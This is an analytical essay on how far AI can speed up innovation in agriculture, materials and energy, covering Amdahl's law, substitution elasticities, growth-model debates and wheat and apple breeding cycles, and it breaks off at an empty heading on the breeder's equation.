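# Limits of AI-Accelerated Innovation in Agriculture, Materials and Energy

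## What faster computation speeds up, and what it leaves waiting

AI-accelerated innovation is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to shorten the time between an idea and a product in use. In agriculture, materials science and energy, the product is a physical thing, such as a wheat variety, an alloy, a battery or a power station. Part of developing it is cognitive work, which is anything people can do on a computer, including reading, reasoning, design, coding and analysis. The rest consists of physical steps, in which people or machines must grow, make, measure, age, build or move something.

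In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, Nathan DeBardeleben (2026) of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government facility, asked what would hold science back if machines became better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly every scientific task that needs only a computer. He set aside whether or when this will happen. For crops, materials and power stations, what would hold progress back depends on the stage a project has reached.

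### From idea to use

A physical innovation goes through roughly seven stages: idea, design, first sample, testing, scaling up, approval and adoption. The stages overlap, and a failed test often sends a project back to design.

AI helps most at the start of research, when a model can search the literature, propose candidates and screen them by simulation. Microsoft claims that its research platform, Microsoft Discovery, found a new coolant for data centres in about 200 hours, and estimates that other methods would have taken months or years. The result was a prototype with promising properties, still far from being used. Such speed can also depend on earlier physical work. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts in seconds a protein structure that once took a whole doctoral thesis to determine. Karthik Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that the data behind it took about 100,000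 PhD-years to produce. Models have much less to work from where nobody has made such measurements.

Design is mostly cognitive work too. For another cooling project, Microsoft and the Swiss start-up Corintis used AI to design hair-thin channels, patterned like the veins of a leaf, that carry liquid through a chip, according to Verdict's *Microsoft claims breakthrough in AI chip cooling technology*.

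The pace slows once engineers start making physical samples. Microsoft's cooling channels had to be deep enough to carry coolant without clogging, but shallow enough to leave the silicon strong. The company went through four design iterations in a year, while its engineers also worked on a leak-proof package, a coolant formula and etching methods. Software can quickly propose a fifth design, but someone still has to etch it, fill it with coolant and check for leaks.

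Testing comes next. Judy Priest, a technical chief in Microsoft's cloud business, said in Verdict that once the design worked she wanted to test its reliability. AI can pick the most informative tests, but it can analyse the readings only after they have been taken. For new drugs, *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists the waits that follow even a brilliant hypothesis: days to weeks to synthesise the compound, weeks to months for toxicity tests, years for clinical trials and decades for long-term observation.

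Scaling up, approval and adoption depend least on computation. Duraisamy, a turbulence researcher, uses commercial aviation as an example. AI can help design a better wing, but to scale up, the manufacturer must then build a supply chain and new production lines. AI can plan the layout and write the control software. For approval, regulators want evidence from prototypes and thousands of hours of physical tests. AI can draft the application, but only once there are test results to include. Adoption means retraining pilots and replacing fleets worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and an airline whose aircraft are in good condition has little reason to replace them quickly.

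### Waiting for the last result

Most projects involve many rounds of designing, making and testing. Cycle time is the time from the start of one round until the next can start. Serial time is the time taken by steps that must each wait for the result of the one before. A bottleneck is the step that limits the pace of the whole project, so speeding up the other steps helps little.

A project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks illustrates all three. They connected OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to a self-driving laboratory, in which software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. The aim was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which produces proteins with the machinery of cells but without living cells. By OpenAI's count, the laboratory ran more than 36,000 different reactions in six rounds. The preprint, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to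 optimize the cost and titer*, reports a cost per gram of protein 40% below the previous best and a yield per litre 27% higher.

The six rounds took six months, according to ManufacturingTomorrow, so each took about a month on average. Robots ran thousands of reactions in parallel within each round, but the rounds had to run in sequence because GPT-5 used the results of each one to plan the next. Doubling the number of reactions per round would have produced more data, but it would have shortened the project only if the extra data had made a whole round unnecessary.

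Two papers from 2026 identify testing as the bottleneck in research. *Scaling Science* (2026) argues that as hypotheses come faster, the main limit shifts to evaluation and physical feedback. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) argues that AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) can already automate much of the planning, analysis and writing, but a hypothesis still needs a real experiment to confirm it. It treats self-driving laboratories as a partial remedy, since a person usually still decides whether a proposed experiment is feasible and worth running. Both arguments are about how research works, and neither measures how much time a typical project loses at the bench.

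### Mathematics and software, where the loop stays inside the computer

Mathematical work needs no field trials or furnaces. An AI system can propose a proof, and if a person or another AI system writes it in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check every step. Software is similar, because a programmer can run new code at once and see whether it passes its tests. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) observes that feedback in physical, biological and clinical work is slower and costs more, because it comes through hardware, laboratories, experts or regulators. This feedback is also less conclusive than a valid proof, which settles a theorem. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes physical verification as slow, partial and itself in need of interpretation. For example, a good harvest on one farm does not show how the same seed will grow in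 a different soil.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that, according to the company, its model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. A month later OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. DeBardeleben reports that an unreleased model produced them after OpenAI gave it roughly 4,000 open problems, and that an average result used the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

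It is not yet known how many of the 722 manuscripts are correct. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that one of the three contained a sign error and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more, according to Mint. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to prove correct or correctable, but he worries about the proofs that Lean has not checked. Still, OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts quickly, whereas a plant breeder who finds a comparable mistake in a field trial may have to wait a year to plant it again.

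*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) credits automatic checking with removing a critical bottleneck in mathematics and theoretical computer science, which slightly overstates the change because some results now wait for human readers instead. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match the proof in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, so mathematicians have two arguments to understand. OpenAI is also holding back a 1,147-page proof of a later claim, about the equations of particle physics known as Yang–Mills theory, until a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

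A second piece of DeBardeleben's evidence comes from a contest with simpler rules. In mathematics, a graph is a set of points joined by lines. The degree-diameter problem asks how many points a graph can have if each point has at most a given number of neighbours (the degree) and a path of at most a given number of lines joins any two points (the diameter). A program can routinely check an entry by counting the points and their neighbours and measuring the shortest paths. An online table lists the largest known graph for each of 126 combinations of degree and diameter. DeBardeleben counted 192 record replacements in the table's log between January and 7 October 2026, across 80 of the 126 combinations.

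Earlier progress was far slower. *Sixty Years of the Degree-Diameter Problem* (Comellas, 2023) reports that the previous fifteen years had brought little beyond a few small graphs that were hard to find. *New results on the degree-diameter problem for undirected graphs* (Comellas, 2025) presents fourteen record graphs found since May 2013.

DeBardeleben warns that the historical log is incomplete and that the burst does not establish AI as the cause, although it coincides with the arrival of AI-assisted search. This caution is justified, because an earlier burst came without language models. *New record graphs in the degree-diameter problem* (Loz and Širáň, 2008) improved many entries by combining a mathematical construction called a voltage graph with random computer search. A strong model working without tools also fell well short of the record in *The Endless Exam* (2026), a collection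 of construction problems for AI models. For degree 4 and diameter 5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced a graph with 203 points, against a record of 364. AI assistance remains a plausible cause of much of the 2026 burst, but ordinary search programs and instant checking, both available because the work is done entirely on a computer, probably deserve a good part of the credit.

### The scarcity inversion

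DeBardeleben expects a change he calls the "scarcity inversion". Universities and laboratories now ration experts' time. If machine reasoning becomes abundant, he argues, four other things will limit the pace of research: selection (choosing which questions deserve resources), physical access (getting experiments, measurements or observations done), validation (determining which claims the evidence supports) and institutional choice (having an accountable body decide what to do about those claims). *AI-Augmented Science and the New Institutional Scarcities* (2026) starts from a similar diagnosis. It treats peer review and grant panels as ways to ration qualified human attention, and argues that AI unsettles them.

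DeBardeleben illustrates the inversion with an imagined search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents generate ten thousand compositions, and simulations cut them to forty. The programme picks six to synthesise, but only two fit into the instrument schedule, and still only two would fit if the agents generated a million compositions.

He also raises the objection that selecting and validating are largely reasoning, so capable agents should reduce the effort they take as well. He replies that inference cannot supply a measurement nobody has made, or authority, which has to come from an institution. This reply works best for physical access. It is weaker for selection, since a model that chose very well might need only a few experiments where people now need hundreds, though each of those experiments would still take as long to run.

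The essay's hard evidence comes from mathematics and software. It shows that candidates can accumulate very quickly, but not how long they would wait for physical testing. The conclusion also favors national laboratories, whose instruments would become more valuable. Evidence for physical limits has to come from agriculture, materials and energy themselves, where delays take four main forms.

### Four kinds of waiting

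Organisms take time to grow. An apple breeder who crosses two trees can read the seedlings' DNA within weeks, but usually has to wait several years to taste the first fruit.

Field trials have to wait for the right season and weather. A trial of drought-tolerant maize in a wet summer yields almost no evidence about how the maize handles drought. Plots on another continent might help, but more plots in the same district do not help much because they all get the same weather.

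Wear takes time to appear. A manufacturer may want to promise that a new solar panel will last 25 years, but nobody has observed that design for 25 years. Engineers speed up the damage by testing panels under harsher conditions, and then have to argue that heat in a test chamber causes the same damage as decades on a roof.

In construction, some steps must wait for others. A crew building a power station must lay the foundations and give the concrete time to harden before it can install the turbine. Extra workers can shorten some of these jobs, but they cannot change the order.

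### Delays that nature fixes and delays that people could remove

A rough way to separate the two kinds of delay is to ask whether a delay would remain if the project had all the staff, money, equipment and permits it could use. The apple tree's juvenile years would remain, at least for that kind of tree under ordinary growing conditions. Many other delays would shrink, and AI or robots could help shorten them.

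Scarce labour is the easiest case. Clinical trials often start late because staff must search patient records by hand for people who qualify. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* suggests that AI matching could ease this. Trials would start sooner, but observing each patient would still take just as many months. Scarce equipment kept four samples out of the instrument schedule in DeBardeleben's imagined campaign, and a second instrument would have made room for them. A lack of money delays a factory that has a finished design but no investor.

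Regulatory approval is harder to classify because it can involve both delays that faster computation could shorten and delays that it could not. An application may wait months for review, and AI could help the official read it faster. But if the rules also require three seasons of field results, the applicant still needs three seasons unless the regulator decides to accept less evidence, which is a decision about risk that faster computation does not settle.

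Most of the month that each round takes at Ginkgo looks avoidable. A cell-free reaction typically runs for hours, so the chemistry can hardly account for the delay. Preparing materials, scheduling machines and checking results are likelier causes, and better automation could shorten all three. DeBardeleben expects self-driving laboratories to help most where samples, protocols and instruments can be standardized, and less where research depends on field campaigns, large facilities or observations that nobody can repeat. By that reasoning, work on small battery cells should benefit sooner than wheat trials or new types of reactor.

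## Why one slow step limits the whole, and the ways round it

The more of a project's time goes on physical steps, the less the project gains from faster reasoning. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made the basic argument in 1967 about programs in which only part of the work can be split among many processors, but it applies just as well to a breeding programme.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose that cognitive work takes up a fraction p of a project's duration and physical steps take up the rest, 1 − p. If AI makes the cognitive work s times faster, that part shrinks to p/s, while the physical part still takes 1 − p. The new duration is the sum of the two. The speed-up factor S is the old duration divided by the new one:

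S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a project takes 100 months, 30 of cognitive work and 70 of physical work, AI that does the cognitive work 100 times faster cuts those 30 months to nine days. The whole project then takes 70.3 months, which is only about 1.4 times faster. Infinitely fast AI would save just nine more days. For the whole project to become ten times faster, the physical steps must take less than a tenth of the original total time, however good the AI is.

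Speeding up the cognitive work also means that any improvement to the physical steps shortens the project by a larger proportion. If engineers halve the 70 physical months without any help from AI, the project falls from 100 months to 65, a cut of 35%. If they do it after AI has cut the cognitive work to nine days, the project falls from 70.3 months to 35.3, a cut of almost 50%.

The formula assumes that steps don't overlap and that the amount of physical work stays the same. Both assumptions often fail in practice. If analysts work on last season's harvest while the next crop is growing, their work doesn't lengthen the project, so speeding it up saves no time and the formula overestimates the benefit of AI. But an AI that plans experiments better might reach the goal in three rounds where people needed six, which would halve the physical time too. The formula then underestimates the benefit,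 and most of the disagreement about AI and physical research is over how large this underestimate is.

### When thinking can replace experiments

Economists have a formula that allows one input to replace another in part. Let C be the amount of cognitive work, E the amount of experiments and Y the research output:

Y = (aC^r + (1 − a)E^r)^(1/r)

The weight of cognitive work is a, which lies between 0 and 1. How easily one input can replace the other depends on r. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r). An elasticity of 0.5 means that when reasoning becomes 10% cheaper relative to experiments, an efficient laboratory will raise its ratio of reasoning to experiments by about 5%. At an elasticity of 0, the two inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

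Suppose a is 0.5 and C and E both start at 1, so Y is also 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.5/C + 0.5/E). As C grows without limit, 0.5/C approaches zero and Y approaches 1/0.5, or 2. At an elasticity of 0.8, r is −0.25 and Y approaches 0.5^(−4), or 16. Unlimited reasoning with the same number of experiments therefore doubles output in the first case and multiplies it by 16 in the second. For any weight a and any elasticity σ below 1, the ceiling is (1/(1 − a))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

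| Elasticity | Ceiling if cognitive work has weight 0.3 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 2 times | 3.3 times |
| 0.8 | 4.2 times | 16 times | 123 times |
| 0.9 | 25 times | 512 times | about 51,000 times |
| 1 | no ceiling | no ceiling | no ceiling |

The row for 0.5 is Amdahl's law. The two formulas are identical when r is −1, C is the speed of cognitive work and a is its share of the time, so the row gives the same 1.4 as the 100-month project. Anyone who expects much more than Amdahl's law allows is in effect claiming that reasoning can replace experiments more easily than this row assumes.

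The elasticity also affects how quickly output approaches its ceiling. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, 100 times as much cognitive work raises output to 1.98 times its starting level, which is nearly all of the possible gain. At an elasticity of 0.8, the same increase raises output to only about 5.3 times its starting level, about a third of the ceiling, so further improvements in AI would keep raising output for a long time.

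### What the evidence says about the elasticity

Most estimates use data from whole economies and measure how easily capital (machines, buildings, software) can replace labour. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use 0.3 as their baseline for how easily one task can replace another. They cite a meta-analysis with a mean of 0.3 for capital and labour, and newer studies that found 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They treat these figures as upper limits for substitution between tasks, because firms can also respond to cheap machines by using them for tasks that people used to do. This makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than tasks are.

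Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, take a higher range, 0.45 to 0.87, from another review of the same kind of research. With equal weights, the ceiling is 1.8 times at the bottom of that range and about 100 times at the top, so the ceiling would remain very uncertain even if everyone agreed on this literature.

Jones and Tonetti also offer evidence from computing, which is a closer parallel to AI reasoning. Computing has become vastly cheaper and more plentiful since the 1970s. If it could easily replace other inputs, its owners should have collected a growing share of the economy's income. In American private business, that share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, as we would expect if the elasticity of substitution were below 1. But the computers of those decades mostly calculated and stored things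 and did not choose experiments, so the evidence applies to AI only if better reasoning meets the same obstacles as faster arithmetic.

Hardly any estimates of the elasticity of substitution exist for research itself. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a first estimate for AI companies, where researchers need computing power to run their experiments. In its baseline model, computing power and researchers' labour replace each other easily. An alternative model, which allows for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced systems, gives an elasticity close to zero, meaning that the two can hardly replace each other. Both results rest on thin data on computing and wages. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves several possible bottlenecks open, among them human labour, computing for experiments and high-quality data. *Efficiency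 vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes an elasticity between 0 and 1 for the tasks of AI research and leaves the role of experiments to later work. Since economists have not settled the elasticity even for AI research, where experiments run on chips, nobody should claim to know it for wheat research.

Some forecasts assume a value for the elasticity of substitution between cognitive work and everything else that research needs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an elasticity of 1 and gives cognitive work a weight of 0.7. Then 100 times as much cognitive work multiplies the combined research input by about 25, before the paper's allowance for diminishing returns. With the same weight and an elasticity of 0.5, it would multiply that input by 3.3.

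The weight of 0.7 is also problematic because it comes from labour's share of US research and development spending, and some of that labour is handling samples or walking through fields. More importantly, shares of money can differ greatly from shares of time. In a crop trial, salaries may take up most of the budget. Waiting for the wheat to ripen may take most of the year and can determine when the project ends, but it hardly appears in the accounts because it costs almost nothing.

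### Weak links in models of growth

Some growth models treat an economy like a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones describe production as a large set of tasks with an elasticity of substitution below 1, so that every task is essential. As machines take over more tasks, the automated goods become cheap and plentiful, and spending moves to the tasks that machines cannot do. The economist William Baumol described this pattern, known as Baumol's cost disease, in 1967.

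If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth in this model can stay steady. Labour still earns about two thirds of all income, even though people do an ever smaller share of the tasks. If machines take over every task in research, income in theory becomes infinite in finite time. With an elasticity below 1, this happens only if every research task is automated, while with an elasticity of exactly 1, automating a large enough share is sufficient.

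Aghion and colleagues apply the model to a superintelligence that improves only cognitive tasks. They think the direct effect on output could be modest, because physical tasks are essential too. The effect could be enormous if the superintelligence also finds ways to raise productivity at physical tasks, which their equations allow, but they give reasons to doubt that it would. Good ideas may grow scarcer, like fish in an overfished pond, and greater intelligence would not replenish them. Laws of nature may also limit an essential task. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have made only modest gains in efficiency and are constrained by Carnot's theorem. The theorem limits the fraction of heat that any engine can turn into work, and the limit depends only on the temperatures the engine runs between. With steam at 600°C and cooling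 water at 30°C, it is about 65%. A brilliant engineer could find a material that withstands hotter steam, but could not exceed the limit at a given temperature.

Jones and Tonetti estimate the size of this limit. If a group of tasks accounts for a share s of the economy and machines become infinitely good at them, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)), the same ceiling as before. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so at their elasticity σ of 0.3, infinitely productive software would add less than 1% to output. If AI did all the work people can do remotely on a computer, which they put at a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth at the same elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.75, it would more than triple.

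In their account of American history, private business would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) between 1950 and 2023 if firms had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950. The growth came from moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. In farming, one of their examples, productivity rose by 3.3% a year between 1950 and 2021, against 1.2% in private business as a whole, although most crops still gave one harvest a year. A slow cycle limits how often farmers and breeders can try something new, but each try can still bring a large gain.

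They then simulate two futures. If machines improve at the pace typical of private business, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than without any acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

The results depend on some rough inputs. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over and when, a measurement they themselves call heroic. They also assume that people get 0.5% better at their tasks each year, a rate they chose partly by introspection. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, quotes their fastest case as 13% growth by 2040, presumably from a later version of the paper, and expects at least 30% because automation will come earlier than they assume. Coey (2026),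 in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between the two camps to how seriously each takes weak links. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that the large gains will not come until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

The models have a more basic limitation for crops and power stations. Their weak links are tasks that people still do, so replacing a field technician with a robot removes one. But the robot still has to wait for the growing season, which the equations don't include.

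*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by Benjamin Jones (2025), another economist of the same surname, models research directly. It divides research into tasks for people and tasks for machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. The effect of AI then depends on the share of tasks it can do, how well it does them and how severe the bottlenecks are. Jones uses the model to work out what Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has called the marginal returns to intelligence. If machines account for 20% of a research budget, a small improvement of 1% in their productivity speeds up progress by 0.2%. Further improvements have less effect, because machines get cheaper relative to the work they do and their share of the budget falls.

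### Erdil and Besiroglu's reply

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for and against explosive growth, which they define as the world economy growing at least 30% a year, about ten times today's rate. They wrote before Jones and Tonetti, so they respond to earlier versions of the weak-link argument. They accept that bottlenecks exist, but complain that people who invoke them rarely calculate how much growth the bottlenecks would still allow.

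In their own calculation, they assume that AI takes over 90% of all tasks at practically no cost and that the elasticity is one third, which they consider pessimistic. Output then rises 32-fold. If this happened over ten years, growth would average about 41% a year, which would count as explosive even though people still did a tenth of the tasks. If people still did a quarter of the tasks, output would rise eightfold, and the change would have to take less than eight years for growth to pass the 30% mark.

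For the same 90% and the same elasticity, Jones and Tonetti's ceiling formula gives a gain of only 3.2 times. Erdil and Besiroglu's figure is exactly ten times as high only because they assume that all the people and machines AI frees move to the remaining tenth of the tasks, giving each task ten times as much input. Jones and Tonetti's formula holds that input fixed. Benjamin Jones also lets laboratories shift their budgets. In his model, if machines did half of all research tasks at no cost and the elasticity were 0.5, progress per dollar would be four times that of an all-human laboratory. Half of that gain would come from the shift.

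For physical research, the most important question in this debate is whether people and equipment can be moved to the slow step. With ten times as many people, tractors and plots, researchers can run ten times as many trials, but they still have to wait for the crop to ripen. The larger gains are therefore plausible where the bottleneck is a shortage of workers or equipment, and much less so where it is time that parallel work can't shorten.

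Erdil and Besiroglu also question how long the remaining tasks would stay unautomated. In their model, the last tasks are the most valuable to automate, because doing so removes the last bottlenecks. If AI took over 1% of tasks each year, growth would start slowly and become extremely fast near full automation. Jones and Tonetti find the same pattern, so the two sides disagree mainly about timing. Erdil and Besiroglu think the slowest plausible path from noticeable economic effects to full automation would take 30 to 40 years.

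They assess the physical objections separately. Land and energy will eventually limit growth, but people have built on only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and use a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches the planet. They consider it unlikely (a probability of 10 to 33%) that inputs such as land, energy or physical capital will prevent explosive growth, and very unlikely (1 to 10%) that fundamental physical limits will. They also expect the obstacles to be correlated, since an intelligence that overcomes one would probably be good at overcoming others. Overall, they judge explosive growth this century about as likely as not, provided that AGI (AI able to do roughly all the cognitive work that people do) arrives this century.

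They also concede that treating AI as infinitely productive exaggerates the gain. If AI added only nine times the present input to each task, output could rise about tenfold at most, even with full automation. They call the difficulty of automating physical work, such as through general-purpose robotics, one of the more compelling reasons to doubt explosive growth, and they admit that the transition could take a long time.

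Their question is also about the growth of the whole economy, which can differ from the pace of any one kind of research. An economy could grow 30% a year by building more data centres and factories while a new apple variety still took decades. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* acknowledges that research might take a fixed few years to produce results, but argues that this lag would delay a burst of progress without cancelling it. That holds if the lag occurs only once, but it recurs with each generation of a crop or reactor that has to build on tests of the one before.

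### Five ways round a slow step

The elasticity reflects how well researchers can manage with fewer or faster experiments, and it rises when they find a new way to do so. There are five main ways, and AI could help with all of them.

The cheapest way round a slow step is to get more out of existing data. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity allowed. Nobody explained this convincingly until 1915, when Albert Einstein showed that general relativity accounted for the discrepancy. The crucial measurements had been available for more than half a century. Agricultural stations, steelworks and power companies hold large archives that nobody has studied closely, and AI might find comparable clues in them. The method fails when the archive lacks the relevant variation. For example, fifty years of yields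 from fields that farmers always fertilised contain almost no information about how the same varieties grow without fertiliser.

Simulation replaces the experiment with a calculation. It works well where scientists know the governing equations and can measure the inputs, as when engineers calculate the stresses in a bridge. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992 and relies on simulation to judge whether its ageing stockpile still works, but it can check its programs against more than a thousand earlier explosions. A simulation of something new has no such record to be checked against. Even when the equations are known, they may not predict far ahead. Small errors in today's weather data grow so quickly that forecasts lose most of their value after about two weeks, so no breeder can calculate next summer's rain and skip the field trial.

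Researchers can also choose their experiments better. Suppose an agronomist wants to find the saltiest water that a new variety can tolerate, and the answer is one of 1,024 possible levels. Testing the levels one after another could take 1,023 trials, but starting in the middle and halving the range after every result takes ten. No method can guarantee an answer in fewer yes-or-no trials, because each trial can be sure of ruling out at most half of the remaining levels. If the levels are equally likely at the start, even a perfect reasoner needs ten trials on average, unless each trial yields more than a yes or a no.

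But these ten trials must run in sequence, because each result determines the next level to test. If each takes a season and the agronomist gets one season a year, the efficient method takes ten years. Planting all 1,023 trials at once would give the answer after a single season. A good compromise uses 62 trials over two years, with 31 in the first year to narrow the range to 32 levels and 31 in the second to find the right one. A planner that is very good at reducing the number of experiments may therefore be bad at saving time.

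The fourth way is to run experiments in parallel, which saves time but takes more land, equipment and money. A self-driving laboratory does this on a small scale, and robots that built more robots could do it on a very large one. It works as long as researchers can list the experiments in advance. A breeder cannot cross the best grandchildren of two plants until those grandchildren exist, however many fields are available. Trials in the same district also add less information than independent trials would, because they share the same weather.

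The last option is to switch to a technology with a shorter cycle. Plant scientists often study thale cress, a small weed that goes from seed to seed in about six weeks, because they can see several generations in the time winter wheat takes to produce one. Ginkgo also shortens the cycle by making proteins without living cells, so nobody has to wait for cells to grow. In energy, a company that makes thousands of small units gets more chances to correct its mistakes than one that builds a single large plant every decade.

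Such a switch can shorten the wait far more than better analysis, but it may not solve the original problem. A gene that makes thale cress grow faster in a heated chamber may do nothing for wheat in a cold field, and the only way to find out is to grow the wheat. The quicker technology may also be a poor substitute for the product people want. Yeast can make some milk proteins within days, but it cannot make an apple. And if the new technology needs its own factories and permits, building the factories and getting the permits will be slow steps at the start.

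### How much could a greater intelligence infer?

All five ways depend on how much a reasoner can learn from a given amount of data. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks people badly underestimate this. "That Alien Message" (2008), an essay of his, describes a world much like ours whose inhabitants are far more intelligent on average. One night the stars begin to change brightness in a pattern, which turns out to be a message from another universe. The inhabitants have years to think about each fragment, and they work out a great deal about the physics and the creatures on the other side from very little data. Yudkowsky suggests that we would be the slow senders to an AI that thinks fast enough. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third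 frame.

The argument is right that a much better reasoner would surely need fewer observations than people do, perhaps far fewer. One webcam picture contains millions of bits, and the basic laws of physics fit on a few pages. If every bit could rule out half of the remaining theories, a few pictures would be more than enough to identify the right one. Human scientists use data much less efficiently than that, as the long wait for an explanation of Mercury's orbit shows.

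But most bits rule out fewer than half of the theories. Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating beliefs, the odds between two hypotheses after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the observation's probabilities under the two hypotheses. If the observation is equally probable under both, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change, even if the observation is an image of a million pixels.

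The apple is such a case, because Newton's theory and Einstein's predict almost the same fall. An ordinary webcam takes 30 pictures a second, so an apple released from rest falls about two centimetres between the first and third frames. Over that distance the two theories differ by around one part in a billion, which is less than the width of an atom, while a single pixel covers something like a millimetre. Yudkowsky allows for this, since he claims only that the superintelligence would have thought of general relativity, and adds that it might still prefer Newton's theory. Establishing general relativity, as opposed to thinking of it, needed observations of another kind. In 1919 two British expeditions photographed stars near the eclipsed Sun to see how far its gravity bends their light. Einstein predicted twice the bending that Newton's theory gives, so this measurement could distinguish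 between them.

A defender of Yudkowsky could answer that a superintelligence would not need the eclipse, because it would favour the more elegant theory from the start. That may work for fundamental physics, whose laws are compact and hold everywhere. It helps much less with the impurities in a particular ore or with a wheat genome. The genome is the product of countless accidents, so elegance is no guide to which of its 100,000 genes protects the plant from a fungus.

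Existing theory or a large body of data can sometimes settle the result of an experiment in advance, making the experiment unnecessary. For example, AlphaFold often accurately predicts the shapes of proteins that nobody has measured, because they fold by the same rules as measured ones. DeBardeleben's reply that inference cannot supply a measurement nobody has made is therefore slightly too strong. It does hold when two or more hypotheses fit all the existing data but predict different results for a test that nobody has run.

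Plant breeders often face this situation. Two genes that lie close together on a chromosome are usually inherited together. If every high-yielding plant on record carries both and every low-yielding plant carries neither, no analyst, however intelligent, could tell from the yields alone which gene is responsible. Knowledge of similar genes in rice might make one the more likely candidate, but to be certain, the breeder needs plants that carry only one of the two. A superintelligent adviser could pick the best parents and say how many seeds to plant, but the breeder would still have to wait for the seeds to grow.

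## Agriculture: breeding cycles and field seasons

Wheat breeders typically need 10 to 12 years to turn a cross between two plants into a new variety, and apple breeders need 15 to 25. They spend part of that time producing candidates and the rest finding out which are good.

### From a cross to a variety

*Evaluating genomic selection and speed breeding for Fusarium head blight resistance* (Nannuru, Dieseth and colleagues, 2025) describes a spring wheat programme of the size that small and medium-sized breeders run. In the first year, the breeder makes 150 crosses among 100 parents and grows the offspring. The next generation varies widely because each plant inherits a different mixture of its grandparents' genes. The breeder keeps 15,000 plants of roughly the right height and flowering date.

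None of these plants can be a variety yet, because each carries both versions of about half the genes where the original parents differed, so its seeds grow into plants that differ from one another. Wheat fertilises itself, and each round of self-fertilisation halves this share, which falls to about 3% by the sixth generation. In years three to six, the breeder mostly sows one seed from each plant and waits.

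Intensive selection starts in year seven, when the breeder plants 7,500 lines, or families of nearly identical plants, in small plots. The best 1,500 get a second year in plots, and the best 300 go on to yield trials at three sites. Fifty lines are then tested at five sites, and five lines at ten sites for two seasons. In year twelve the breeder enters a single line in the official trials that precede release.

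Trees take longer to breed. Apple breeders at Washington State University plant one tree of each seedling and begin sampling the fruit in the sixth year, according to *Trends in Fruit Quality Improvement From 15 Years of Selection*. Because growers want apples that store well, the breeders keep the fruit in cold storage for two months before judging it, and for up to four months in years seven and eight. In the second phase, they plant five copies of each of the best seedlings at each of three sites and keep them for at least four years, according to *Cost and accuracy of advanced breeding trial designs in apple*, and a third phase follows.

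Seedlings also differ in when they first bear fruit. *Quantitative Traits of Interest in Apple Breeding and Their Implications for Selection* reports a trial in which none fruited in the first two years. Of those that fruited within ten years, about 40% had done so by the fifth year and 93% by the eighth. A breeder who selects early can therefore choose only among the seedlings that have already fruited.

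| Step | Spring wheat | Apple |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing and first offspring | Year 1 | Year 1 |
| Growing plants until the main selection can start | Years 2–6 | Years 2–5 |
| Selection at one site | Years 7–8 | Years 6–8 |
| Trials at several sites | About years 9–12 | At least four years, then a further phase |
| Typical total | 10–12 years | 15–25 years |

### The breeder's equation

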